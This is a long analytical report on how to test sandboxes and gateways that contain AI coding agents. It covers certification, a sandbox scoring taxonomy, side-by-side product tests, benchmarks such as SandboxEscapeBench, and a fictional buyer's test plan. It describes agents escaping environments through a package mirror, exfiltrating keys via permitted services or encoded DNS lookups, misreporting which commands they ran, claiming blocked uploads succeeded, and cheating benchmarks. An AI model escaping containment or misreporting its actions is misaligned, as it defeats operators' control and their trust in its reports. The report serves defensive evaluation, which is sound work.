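INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, is a separation kernel, which divides a computer into partitions that interact only in ways its designer has configured. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) certifies one version of it, on one circuit board with one processor model, at an augmented EAL6, and disclaims any endorsement or warranty. An earlier version needed a separate maintenance entry to cover a different board, according to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) also excludes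 device drivers that run with the kernel's privileges.

The restriction makes sense because any change to the code can introduce a flaw, and a changed setting can open a path that nobody analysed. In the container tests by Lin and colleagues, one extra permission let more exploits through. But every security update also creates a new version, so until the vendor extends the certificate, an operator has to choose between a certified version with known flaws and a patched version without a certificate.

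The laboratory may also be closer to the vendor than the word "independent" suggests. The testing laboratory of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) prepared the 2008 security target for Green Hills, and the 2011 certificate lists SAIC as the evaluating laboratory. The security target followed a US government protection profile, which left less room for claims that suited the vendor.

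The NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for that profile, later withdrew it, citing cost, complexity and the difficulty of keeping certificates up to date. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports a dispute over whether the certificates still had value. A spokesman for SYSGO, a competitor of Green Hills, said that nobody had maintained them since, so flaws discovered later remained in the certified versions. A marketing director at Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant, because the company gives customers updated versions with new evidence, and nobody had published a vulnerability in the product. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, but if customers run updated versions, they depend more on the company's newer evidence than on the certificate.

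A more recent example is the L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, which can host virtual machines. According to sec-certs' *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel CC 1.0.2*, it received an augmented EAL4 certificate in April 2026, valid until April 2031. EAL4 requires resistance to an attacker of "enhanced-basic" strength. The agents that OpenAI set to search the Linux kernel are probably much more capable than that. Their success suggests that five years is a long time to rely on one assumption about attackers, though it doesn't show that L4Re has similar flaws.

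Estimates of certification costs vary too much to be useful. Klein and colleagues quote an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for EAL6, or $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million, for the same kernel.

### Untried inputs and unmodelled parts

Intrusion detectors and endpoint monitors did much worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. A proof covers both equally within its scope, and some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. The project is judging its own work, but it cites similar results from outside researchers who tested C compilers. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and it was the only compiler they tested in which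 they could not find errors that produced wrong code.

The main objection is that systems fail in the parts nobody modelled. seL4's developers, for example, have found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This year, a proof about the agent's framework would probably not have prevented the escape through OpenAI's package mirror, the accidental internet access at Irregular or the Cowork leak.

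Moon and Varshney reply that a mismatch between the specification and the running system is a property of ordinary code, so it doesn't get worse as models improve. That is true, but a more capable agent is more likely to find the mismatch, just as OpenAI's agents found the old flaws in the package mirror. A proof can therefore make one part of a system equally strong against every model while the whole system still gets weaker as models improve.

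A proof is still worth having, though this is a good reason not to treat it as a substitute for testing. If the verified part is sound, testers can focus on the proof's assumptions instead of the whole kernel. For seL4, those assumptions include the correctness of a few hundred lines of assembly code. Its developers already work this way, running hundreds of tests on every code change, many of them on the machine interfaces that the proof assumes are correct.

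## The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy and side-by-side product tests

Very few agent sandboxes come with a proof or a certificate, so most buyers compare products by reading their descriptions. In March 2026 the developer georgebuilds published *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scoring system meant to make those comparisons more exact. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each for strength and granularity, and the project has scored 26 products this way. A few companies have also tested products side by side, and some of their results are worse than the scores suggest.

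### Seven layers and two scores

The layers run from the bottom up:

1. Compute isolation: what separates the agent from the host
2. Resource limits: whether it can use up the host's processor time, memory or disk
3. Filesystem: what it can read, write and delete
4. Network: what it can communicate with
5. Credentials: whether it can see passwords and keys
6. Action governance: which operations it may carry out with the access it has
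7. Observability: whether anyone can see what it did

Strength runs from 0 to 4. A layer with no enforcement gets 0. A layer that the agent can ignore, such as a setting that tells programs to use a proxy, gets 1. A layer gets 2 if a separate program enforces it and the agent can't bypass that program from inside, though the operator can reconfigure it. It gets 3 if the kernel enforces the limit in a way that nobody can loosen during the session. It gets 4 if the hardware enforces the limit or the thing at risk isn't in the sandbox, as when a virtual machine has no network card.

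Granularity is scored from 0 to 3, where 0 means no control, 1 an on/off switch, 2 a list of permitted or forbidden items, and 3 rules that depend on the content of each request. A sandbox can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a sandbox with no network card gets 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity.

The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, links the layers to seven threats. Data exfiltration counts as addressed if the filesystem, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2, and as partly addressed if only one or two of them do. The other threats have similar rules.

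### Scoring an invented product

Suppose a company sells Pinfold, a cloud service for coding agents. The scoring guide has a table of common mechanisms, which gives these scores:

| Layer | How Pinfold does it | Strength | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A microVM for each agent | 4 | 1 |
| Resources | Fixed processor, memory and disk for each microVM | 4 | 2 |
| Filesystem | A fresh system for each session, with the project added | 4 | 1 |
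| Network | A setting that asks programs to use a filtering proxy | 1 | 2 |
| Credentials | Only approved keys reach the agent, which can read them | 2 | 2 |
| Actions | A list of forbidden commands | 1 | 2 |
| Observability | A log of every command | 2 | 2 |

The strength scores in order, 4/4/4/1/2/1/2, make up Pinfold's "fingerprint". The threat ratings follow mechanically:

| Threat | Layers that count | Rating |
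|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Filesystem, network, credentials | Partly addressed |
| Supply-chain compromise | Filesystem, network, observability | Partly addressed |
| Destroying local files | Compute, filesystem | Addressed |
| Destroying remote resources | Network, actions | Not addressed |
| Moving to other systems | Network, compute | Partly addressed |
| Effects that outlast the session | Compute, filesystem, actions | Partly addressed |
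| Escape | Compute (at least 3), resources | Addressed |
| Denial of service | Resources, compute | Addressed |

The guide treats the two kinds of destruction as one threat and uses the lower rating, so Pinfold addresses two threats out of seven.

The fingerprint is useful for seeing where to look, and here the network's score of 1 stands out. According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, which gives a false sense of security.

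The threat ratings are less reliable. Pinfold is rated as "partly" addressing data exfiltration, but an agent could read its keys, ignore the proxy and send the keys anywhere in a single request. The rating counts the filesystem and credential layers, though neither would block this.

If the company replaces the proxy setting with a kernel filter that allows only listed addresses, the network score rises to 3 and data exfiltration becomes "addressed". But the agent can still read its keys and send them to any approved address that accepts uploads, much as in the Cowork leak. The threat rules use only strength, so a filter that can't inspect requests counts as much as one that inspects every upload.

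### Where the 26 scores came from

The guide ranks evidence in four levels: hands-on testing, source code, official documentation, and inference from sources such as blog posts. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, nearly every product entry was inferred from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The guide acknowledges this, calls such scores preliminary, and tells scorers to choose the lower number when in doubt.

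The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy counts a protection as on in a product's fingerprint even if it is off by default, and records the default setting in a note. A buyer who compares only fingerprints would therefore credit a product with protection that many of its users never enable.

The project also supplies ast-probe, a program that runs inside a sandbox and scores what it finds. The guide recommends using the probe's scores over scores based on documents, which is sensible for the filesystem or the network but bad advice for layers outside the sandbox. The probe can't detect logging that happens outside the sandbox, so a product could lose points for putting its monitor where the agent can't reach it. The probe may also mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for no isolation at all.

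### Taking the highest score at each layer

No product covers all seven layers well, so georgebuilds recommends stacking products and taking the higher score at each layer. For example, E2B, a microVM service, scores 1 for credentials and has no score for actions. Warden, a policy tool, scores 2 for both, so combining the two gives a stack that scores 2 on those layers and keeps E2B's 4 for compute.

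This works for finding gaps, but the combined score can easily be too high. Suppose an operator runs a kernel-enforced network filter inside a microVM. The stack gets 4 for compute and 3 for the network. As with OpenShell inside a microVM, an agent that takes over the guest's kernel can switch the filter off. The network score then no longer applies, though the compute score still does.

As a safeguard, the guide caps the strength of a layer enforced inside the sandbox at that of the compute layer. But here the compute layer scores 4 because of the hypervisor, so the filter's score stays at 3. The cap should come from whatever separates the agent from the filter, which here is the guest's kernel.

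Stacking also depends on the two products working together. *AI Code Sandboxes* checked whether operators could add seven standard Linux protections to five sandbox products. gVisor silently discards one of them, a profile for the access-control system AppArmor. Daytona, a container product, blocks five of the seven unless the operator changes its source code. Anyone who only added up the scores would count protections that never took effect. Running a probe inside the finished stack, as the scoring guide suggests, could catch some of these cases.

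The rule can also be too harsh. georgebuilds combines Claude Code's built-in sandbox with nono, another local sandbox, and gets the same score as nono alone. Claude Code's sandbox therefore adds nothing to the score, although an agent might have to defeat both.

### Scoring OpenAI's failed environment

In the TechRadar piece, Coder's chief executive also tries to use public disclosures to score the OpenAI environment that failed in July, and concludes that this is mostly impossible. OpenAI called the environment highly isolated without naming the isolation mechanism, and its public write-up did not cover resource limits or the filesystem. The chief executive estimates 2 for the network and 0 or 1 each for credentials and actions, and calls observability partial.

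The estimated network score reaches its threshold and the estimated credential score doesn't, so data exfiltration is partly addressed whatever the filesystem score was. These estimates are enough to settle the rating, though the piece says that nobody can mark the threat as addressed because OpenAI never disclosed the inputs.

The rating for moving to other systems is much worse, because the rules would mark the threat as *addressed* for an environment from which agents broke into another company's systems. That rating requires a 2 for the network and a 2 for compute. OpenAI's later technical report says that each run had its own container, and the scoring guide gives an ordinary container a 2.

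A score of 2 means that the agent can't bypass the program that enforces the limit, but the program may still have flaws like those in OpenAI's package mirror. A scorer who examined each permitted service would have nowhere in the taxonomy to record the result.

The chief executive identifies two other omissions, both of which mattered in July. No layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as automatically shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. The observability score also depends on what the logs contain, not on how quickly a warning reaches a person. Coder sells environments for running coding agents, so it has an interest in persuading buyers that sandboxes differ in quality, but these criticisms seem right.

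### Five products on one machine

*AI Code Sandboxes* measured its five products on a single server in May 2026, using each product's default settings. One test took 14 kernel features with a history of exploits and counted how many a program in the sandbox could reach. Another ran 28 checks for host details that leaked into the sandbox. The strength column shows the rating the taxonomy gives each product's type of isolation.

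| Product | Isolation | Strength | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Daytona | Container | 2 | 11 | 10 |

Two of the three microVMs did no better than the container on risky features. They could still be harder to escape, because an exploit inside a microVM would often compromise only the guest. But the three products that scored 4 clearly differ. For instance, every thread of E2B's microVM software runs under a system-call filter, while microsandbox's microVM software has no such filter.

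A score for "a Firecracker microVM" also doesn't account for the version in use. E2B's self-hosted edition had used the same Firecracker release for 399 days, and the score would have stayed the same throughout, however many flaws became public in that time.

The study does not combine its measurements into one ranking, because operators have different priorities. It also gives microsandbox's engine no credit for its lack of published vulnerabilities. The engine's developers don't run automated searches for flaws, and the study found no academic analysis of the engine, so probably few people have looked for vulnerabilities.

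### Three hands-on tests

In *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting ordered Claude models to escape their sandbox. The testers bypassed approval prompts so that only the sandbox could stop the models. They built a fake application with a file of secret keys and some user data, and put more fake secrets outside the project's folder. The six attacks were reading the keys, reading outside the folder, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out and running dangerous commands.

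| Sandbox | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Writing outside the folder, gaining privileges | Reading files and using the network; the agent sent out the whole key file |
| nono | Kernel-level isolation | On Linux, could not block a single file inside a permitted folder; the network needed careful set-up |
| OMAC (TNG's own) | Key file, outside files and network | No specific failure reported |
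| Docker sandbox (TNG's own) | Key file, host files and network | The agent could delete everything inside the container |

TNG developed two of the four products, and those two did best. TNG does report that none of the four blocked everything, but not what OMAC let through or how many runs the test included. OMAC asks a person to approve access to files and hosts step by step, so its result may depend partly on who answered the prompts and how. The Docker sandbox arguably didn't fail, because a disposable container is meant to be lost instead of the host machine.

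The results for the two products that TNG doesn't make are more useful. georgebuilds gives Claude Code's sandbox a 3 for network strength, yet in TNG's test the agent sent out the keys. nono has the top granularity score for files, yet on Linux it couldn't protect one file. The products may have changed between March and September, and TNG may have used different settings or operating systems. Either way, a buyer can learn little from a fingerprint that doesn't specify the version and configuration. Common Criteria certificates explicitly apply only to a stated version and configuration.

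TNG switched off the approval prompt, a protection that many users rely on. According to Rashidi, a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin instead excluded attacks that needed a permission-free mode and required contestants to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent. Contestants still produced working attacks on all three products in the category, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest shows what skilled people could find in products set up as intended, but not which of the three is safest.

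Red Hat, which sells the microVM product in its comparison with OpenShell, verified its results more carefully. Its kernel attack altered a marker file that containers on the same machine share in memory. After each attempt, the testers started a fresh container from the same image and read its copy of the file. An altered copy showed that the damage had crossed the boundary, so the testers didn't have to rely on the attacker's own report. They also cleared the shared memory between tests.

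The attack failed inside the microVM because of the way the microVM shares files with the host. The agent never gained control of the guest's kernel, so the "blocked" result doesn't show that the microVM would have contained the damage if the attack had worked there. Red Hat argues that it would have, which is plausible.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* runs inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach, without attacking any of them, so an operator can rerun it easily after every update. A faster mode skips some folders and can miss reachable resources there. ControlPlane, which sells AI security services, runs the tool regularly on various products and publishes the changes, but its announcement contains no comparison of the products.

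With some coding agents, the user has to ask the agent to run the probe, and ControlPlane says the tool doesn't protect against an agent that rewrites the output. This is a realistic concern because some of OpenAI's agents misreported which commands they ran.

### Twenty-four passing tests

A protection can also pass its tests and still do nothing. For example, a developer who has an agent-monitoring business built a mechanism to catch agents that spread an attack over many sessions. It carried part of each session's risk score into the next, and it passed all 24 of its tests.

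The mechanism could never have fired. It capped the risk from one session at 0.20 and carried half of that forward, at most 0.10, but it needed to carry at least 0.12 to catch an attacker who stayed just under the alarm threshold. The tests confirmed that the arithmetic was correct, but none checked whether the total could reach the threshold. A single planted attack would have exposed the problem. After the developer raised the cap, the mechanism worked, but it produced two to five times as many false alarms and was still unusable.

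The same developer built a detector after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents wrote commands into datasets and read them back later. The detector flagged any program that used a file written earlier in the same session. Ordinary data processing does this constantly, such as when a program cleans a table, saves it and reopens it to check the result. The detector stopped every harmless data-processing agent in the developer's tests.

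These results come from one person testing their own system, but they go against the developer's commercial interest, which makes them easier to believe than a vendor's perfect score.

### AgentBound-Bench

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) comes closest to proposing a benchmark for deciding which actions to allow. Two of its three authors work at eBay. Its system, AgentBound, checks each action against the agent's access rights, the agent owner's rules and the website's description of what the action does. Each check returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest. A different, earlier system also called AgentBound controls permissions for MCP servers.

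Each scenario in AgentBound-Bench supplies an action, the three sets of rules and the correct verdict. No AI model takes part, so every system is tested on the same decisions. Kaul and colleagues plan to run each scenario with access rights alone, with either of the other two checks added, and with all three, to see what each check contributes. Their two main measures are accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, and the escape rate, the share of violations that go ahead.

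Accuracy alone can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 scenarios were violations, a system that permitted everything would be 95% accurate but have an escape rate of 100%. An unnecessary review also lowers accuracy as much as an unnecessary refusal, though the review may take only a minute.

The benchmark gives the system each action already described, with its risk and context filled in, and tests whether the system decides correctly. For containment, the larger gap is that it doesn't test whether an agent could act without asking the system, which AgentBound assumes can't happen. Kaul and colleagues promised results in a later release, but none appear to be public as of early December 2026.

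*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes GovernBench, a similar benchmark that its makers have run. It has 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including health care and software engineering, and some contain forged or outdated evidence. The makers froze the rival systems' answers before revealing the human labels, so they couldn't adjust anything to match the labels. But they built the benchmark to test their own product. The large number of cases doesn't help much with this problem, because 60,000 cases from one generator can all share the same accidental clue, as the attacks in the DARPA data did.

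## Which validation methods carry over to layers outside the agent's environment

AgentBound-Bench and GovernBench both test decisions about actions that someone has already described. A layer outside the agent's environment has to work from packets, disk blocks or memory, and the agent may be trying to get past it. Of the seven methods in the earlier cases, bounties and proof carry over to such a layer almost unchanged. Labelled traffic, exploit replay and reachable-code measurement need changes, while attacker emulation and feature scoring hardly carry over. Most of this follows from four ways agents differ from the intruders testers are used to.

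### What is different about agents

In the DARPA evaluations, simulated staff produced the innocent traffic and simulated intruders produced the attacks, so the organisers could label a connection by who had made it. An agent is both the legitimate user and the possible adversary. It may install a library and leak a key in the same session with the same credentials, so a tester can label its actions only by comparing them with what the user asked for. The wording of the request also affects how often an agent does things the user didn't ask for. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and 17.1% when the testers removed that statement. A tester who spells out the limits of every task could therefore have almost no violations to measure.

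Testers of containers and firewalls can also draw on thousands of published flaws, many with working exploits, but nothing similar exists for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. Ninety-two of them involved no adversary; for example, an agent ran a destructive command or published something nobody had asked it to. For 390 of the 487, the sources contain no information about how any controls performed. Kumar and colleagues warn against estimating failure rates from the registry, partly because people seldom report a control that worked. Their employer sells agent-security products, but this warning does little to promote them.

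The registry contains descriptions, not programs that a tester could replay, and existing tests miss part of what it describes. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, start with an instruction that an attacker planted. Other collections are also lopsided. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares 6,297 security incidents from public vulnerability databases with only 46 curated incidents involving agents.

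A known exploit works in the same way until somebody patches the flaw, whereas the agent behind an enforcement layer may be a different model next month. Research on prompt injection gives some idea of how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to each defence. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These defences aren't gateways or hypervisors, so the numbers don't carry over to those layers, but adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often there too. Few researchers study how long a test result stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted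 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 mainly about validity over time.

Finally, an outside layer has less information about what an action means, as the cancelled gym reservation showed. If the tester judges violations from the same limited information, the test will miss whatever the layer misses. The tester has to use a source with more information, such as the server that receives the data.

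### Seven methods compared

| Method | Carries over? | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled traffic | With changes | The tester can tell violations from permitted work, which for agents takes a written policy for each task |
| Attacker emulation | Hardly at all | The tester knows the attacker's habits, and they stay the same |
| Exploit replay | With changes | Future attacks resemble past ones, though many agent violations use no exploit |
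| Reachable-code measurement | With changes | Harm requires a flaw in the layer's code, though a permitted service can do harm without one |
| Bounties | Fully | A captured secret proves that the layer failed, whatever the agent's task was |
| Proof | Fully | Every effect passes through the verified part |
| Feature scoring | Hardly at all | A description of a product reveals how well it holds |

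Google has already moved its bounty from containers to a hypervisor. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (Google, 2024) introduces kvmCTF, in which participants book time in a virtual machine and attack the host through KVM. They prove success by capturing a flag, and only previously unknown flaws count. Rewards run from $10,000 for a limited ability to read memory to $250,000 for a full escape, so the programme can reveal partial failures as well as complete ones.

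A lack of bounty claims is as hard to interpret here as it was for containers. Nobody had submitted anything when Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* covered the launch, but the flaw that Google paid $250,000 for in 2026 was already in the code. The rules also exclude flaws that start in QEMU, the program that emulates hardware devices, though an agent could still exploit them.

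Proof carries over because it covers every possible action, so it doesn't matter that the agent is also the user or that the next model will be more capable. It requires every effect to pass through the verified part, which is easier to ensure outside the agent's environment than inside it. In Airlock, for example, the agent's virtual machine can reach external resources only through a socket device and a file-system device, both served by a second virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues report tests of function and speed but no proof, and their trusted base includes a complete second kernel. They also exclude misuse of permitted services.

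A containment layer that has been proved correct still needs testing on real work. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) separates whether the code applies the policy correctly from whether agents can still do useful work when the policy is enforced. A good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

Gateway testers already have a shared method for exploit replay, written by Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman and published by the RFC Editor in 2023. The tester loads the device heavily with ordinary web traffic while sending it exploits for at least 500 serious, publicly known flaws, preferably at ten per second. A single false alarm on the ordinary traffic invalidates the result. The operator must switch off any setting that lets traffic through when the device fails, and the tester must publish a summary of the configuration.

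All of this except the list of attacks would suit a gateway for agents. An agent can upload a key to an approved service without exploiting a flaw, and the standard treats data-loss protection, the feature meant to catch such an upload, as optional.

Labelled traffic needs a similar change, so that the labels come from a policy instead of the sender. Counting reachable code still makes sense for a hypervisor. For a gateway, the count should also include the services the agent can contact and everything those services can contact, since that was the way out of OpenAI's environment.

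MITRE imitates criminal groups from public reports because it can't use the groups themselves in its tests. A tester of agent containment can run the actual adversary, so a live agent is a better test than a script of what an older model did. MITRE's separate tests for noticing an attack and for stopping it are still worth copying. Feature scores transfer worst, partly because the taxonomy's probe misses monitors outside the sandbox, but they remain a decent checklist.

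### Turning a container escape test into a gateway test

In SandboxEscapeBench, an agent tries to break out of a container and read a hidden text. Suppose a tester wants to adapt it to test an egress gateway that lets a coding agent reach two destinations, a package registry and a service that collects status reports.

The threat model has to change first. Marchand and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to reach the host, but an agent attacking a gateway doesn't need to escape its virtual machine. The tester can therefore give the agent full control of that machine, including the kernel, and check whether data can still get out. Abdollahi and colleagues assume the same level of control for Airlock. The gateway, its handling of DNS lookups and both permitted services are in scope. The tester should order the agent to get the secret out in some runs, hide that order in a document in others,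 and include no attack in the rest, because agents also cause harm without one.

The agent succeeds in the container test by obtaining a secret from outside, but in the gateway test by sending a secret from inside to somewhere it shouldn't go. For the gateway test, the tester puts a new random string among the agent's files as the secret before each run, then searches for it in everything the outside servers received. The gateway's log isn't enough, because it may record a harmful upload as an approved request.

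Encoding makes leaked secrets harder to find. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report an experiment in which the automatic check found five encoded copies of the secret but missed three more, which they recovered later by decoding the saved data. The tester should therefore keep every byte and treat the number of leaks found as a minimum. Asking the agent can't replace this search. In another of their experiments, a rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent reported that it had published successfully.

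Each attack also needs a positive control, a run in which the gateway lets everything through. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks never caused harm even without restrictions, so its failure to cause harm in the restricted runs was not evidence that the restrictions worked.

The container test includes no legitimate work, so under its rules a gateway that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The new test needs permitted downloads and uploads, ideally to the same services that the attacks use. Singh and Srinivasa's largest experiment, with 300 runs, shows how much this matters:

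| Set-up | Secret disclosed, of 36 attack runs | Legitimate tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 6 | 24 |
| Check on each request's destination | 4 | 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 | 12 |
| Sandbox and destination check, with the host delivering approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from the secret file | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped every leak, but also every legitimate task that needed to upload something. Letting the host deliver approved requests brought back both the uploads and the leaks, because the rule checked each request's destination but not its contents. The last setup searched requests for complete lines from the secret file, so it missed those that contained the secret value without its label.

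In a smaller follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that accepted only four exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A version that accepted either form let the uploads through and still blocked the attacks. A tester who had included only attacks would have rated the two versions equally.

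These experiments used one model and tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves, with two repeats of each, so the exact counts don't mean much. Even if 36 independent runs produced no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 8% at the 95% confidence level.

### An outer barrier stronger than the gateway

The remaining change concerns the safety of the test environment. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this environment must be more secure than the target, or the agent may find it easier to break the environment than to do the task. In their fictional benchmark, an agent is supposed to find flaws in programs but instead reads the answers through an exposed management interface.

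SandboxEscapeBench meets the requirement by running each container inside a virtual machine. A gateway is harder to enclose because it is often already the outermost barrier. The safest solution is to run the gateway, the registry and the status service on an isolated network with copies of the packages, and to use the tester's own servers in place of the rest of the internet.

One connection is hard to remove if another company hosts the model. The researchers behind *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of traps for attacking agents, used a proxy that permitted only the model's address. Before each set of runs, they checked that:

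- the agent could reach the model, and only through the proxy
- the agent could reach its target
- the agent could not reach any other outside host
- blocked attempts appeared in a log

This check would have missed the flaws in OpenAI's package mirror, so the tester should also have an agent attack the proxy before the real test. A model that runs inside the isolated network would avoid the problem, but it may not be the model the buyer plans to use.

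Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest hiding random values in places an honest agent has no reason to read, and discarding the score if one appears in the agent's output. They further suggest telling an agent to cheat, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent hasn't compromised it after spending, say, $10,000. They present this budget as a rough guide, not a guarantee, and by late 2026 it looks low, because it would cover seven working Linux kernel exploits at OpenAI's cost of $1,279 each. Raftari adds that the secrets available to tested agents should be fake unless real ones are essential, which limits the damage if the outer barrier fails.

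### Whether to build a shared benchmark now

Rashidi argues for starting now on practical grounds. Without a shared benchmark, a buyer can't learn whether isolation and access control can replace each other or work better together. Much of the test material already exists. Researchers could run products against the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, or against the ways ShellSieve found to bypass lists of forbidden commands.

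A shared benchmark could also require vendors to publish both missed attacks and false alarms. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate behaviour it flags.

However, security tests for AI become outdated quickly. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months, and SandboxEscapeBench stayed useful for about two months. Tests of defences can also become outdated as models improve, because a defence can do well simply because the model ignored the attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges that the attacks in its benchmark are relatively weak against the latest models.

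Saturation is less of a problem for a test of products than for a test of models if a live agent attacks the products. SandboxEscapeBench saturated because the models got better at escaping. In a product test, a better attacker makes the test harder, so scores fall instead of clustering near the maximum. But results from different years aren't comparable, and the tester has to rerun every product whenever the attacker changes.

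Gaming is a more serious worry. Vendors configured their products for MITRE's announced scenarios and would presumably do the same here. Attacks that adapt to each product would help, but a product that withstands them may still be vulnerable to others. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its attacks, cites an older study in which researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

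The agents may also cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit that found ways to exploit every task in several well-known benchmarks. Sharing the test software would also spread its flaws. *BenchShield* (2026) describes an agent that got around a task's restrictions through the sandbox provider's control service. Every benchmark that used the same configuration had the same flaw, and the benchmark designers could not have found it by reading their task files.

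Abdelnabi and colleagues propose to run security benchmarks like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as the systems in use change. Stable tasks would allow comparisons over time, and new ones would cover new flaws. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) offers a way to keep some tasks secret. Everyone uses the same test software and criteria, but an organisation can supply private tasks whose results stay out of public comparisons. A bank could then test a gateway with transfers that its own policy forbids, without showing vendors what to prepare for.

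The case for a shared method is stronger than the case for a shared score. The 2023 gateway standard is a reasonable model because it fixes the traffic, the settings and what the tester must report, while the list of flaws is updated over time. An equivalent for agents could specify the threat model and the positive control, and require the tester to name the attacking model and report the number of attempts and both error rates. Vendors would still advertise their most favorable percentage, but buyers could find out how it was calculated.

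## How a buyer can test a layer without a benchmark

A buyer can write an exact policy for its own agents, services and data, and test the layer against that. The test doesn't need to suit every product and every customer, because the layer only has to work for one organisation.

Suppose Calder Freight, a fictional logistics company with 200 developers, is choosing between two fictional products to contain its coding agents. The agents complete about 500 runs a day, or 10,000 in a month of 20 working days. Each run has roughly 100 actions, which makes 50,000 actions a day. The first product, Sluice, runs each agent in a microVM in a data centre and sends its traffic through a gateway on a separate machine. The second, Paddock, runs on the developer's laptop, where the laptop's kernel restricts the agent's access to files and a local proxy restricts its traffic. Only Sluice is an outside layer,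 but Paddock is cheaper and lets agents use the tools that developers already have.

### Writing down what must not happen

Calder first decides which adversaries the layer must withstand. Its list includes an agent that misreads its task, an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a document, and an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel beneath it. Including kernel flaws makes the choice more expensive, but leaving them out would be hard to defend after what OpenAI's agents found in Linux. Calder excludes developers who steal data on purpose, because they could steal it without an agent.

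It then lists the forbidden outcomes:

- Code, customer records or secrets reach a destination that isn't on the approved list, or an approved destination under somebody else's account.
- The agent changes a file outside its project folder, or any of its own configuration files.
- The agent obtains a developer's personal credentials.
- Data from one agent's run reaches another agent's run.
- The agent publishes a package or changes a live system without a person's approval.

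A tester can look for each of these on a disk or at a receiving server. A rule such as "agents must handle data securely" can't be tested this way, because it doesn't specify which results would violate it.

The rule about configuration files comes from NVIDIA, which considers it mandatory even inside the project folder and even if the user would approve the change. These files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that edits one may later gain more access.

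### Listing every permitted service

OpenAI's agents got out through a package mirror they were allowed to use. Calder therefore lists every service its agents are allowed to contact and asks what an agent could do through each one.

| Service | What an agent could do through it | Limit to test |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Use it to reach the internet, or leave files for other agents | Approved packages only, no uploads, no outside connections on request |
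| Code repository | Push a secret in a branch, or change a build script | One branch per task |
| Issue tracker | Post data where customers can read it | No writing to public projects |
| Model provider | Upload files under an attacker's account | The gateway refuses any credential except Calder's |
| Domain name lookups | Hide data in the names it looks up | Only Calder's own lookup server, with a list of permitted names |

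The list should also include software that acts on the agent's output. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, describes seven sandbox escapes that Pillar's researchers presented at the Black Hat conference. The agents were properly restricted, but trusted software outside their sandboxes interacted with them in ways that broke the boundary. Calder's build server runs new code with the keys to Calder's live systems. An agent that can't reach those systems could write a build script that reaches them, so Calder adds the build server to the list and withholds the keys until a person has reviewed the change.

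The exercise takes a few days and needs no attack. It already shows that Paddock does not restrict domain name lookups.

### Asking the vendors for evidence

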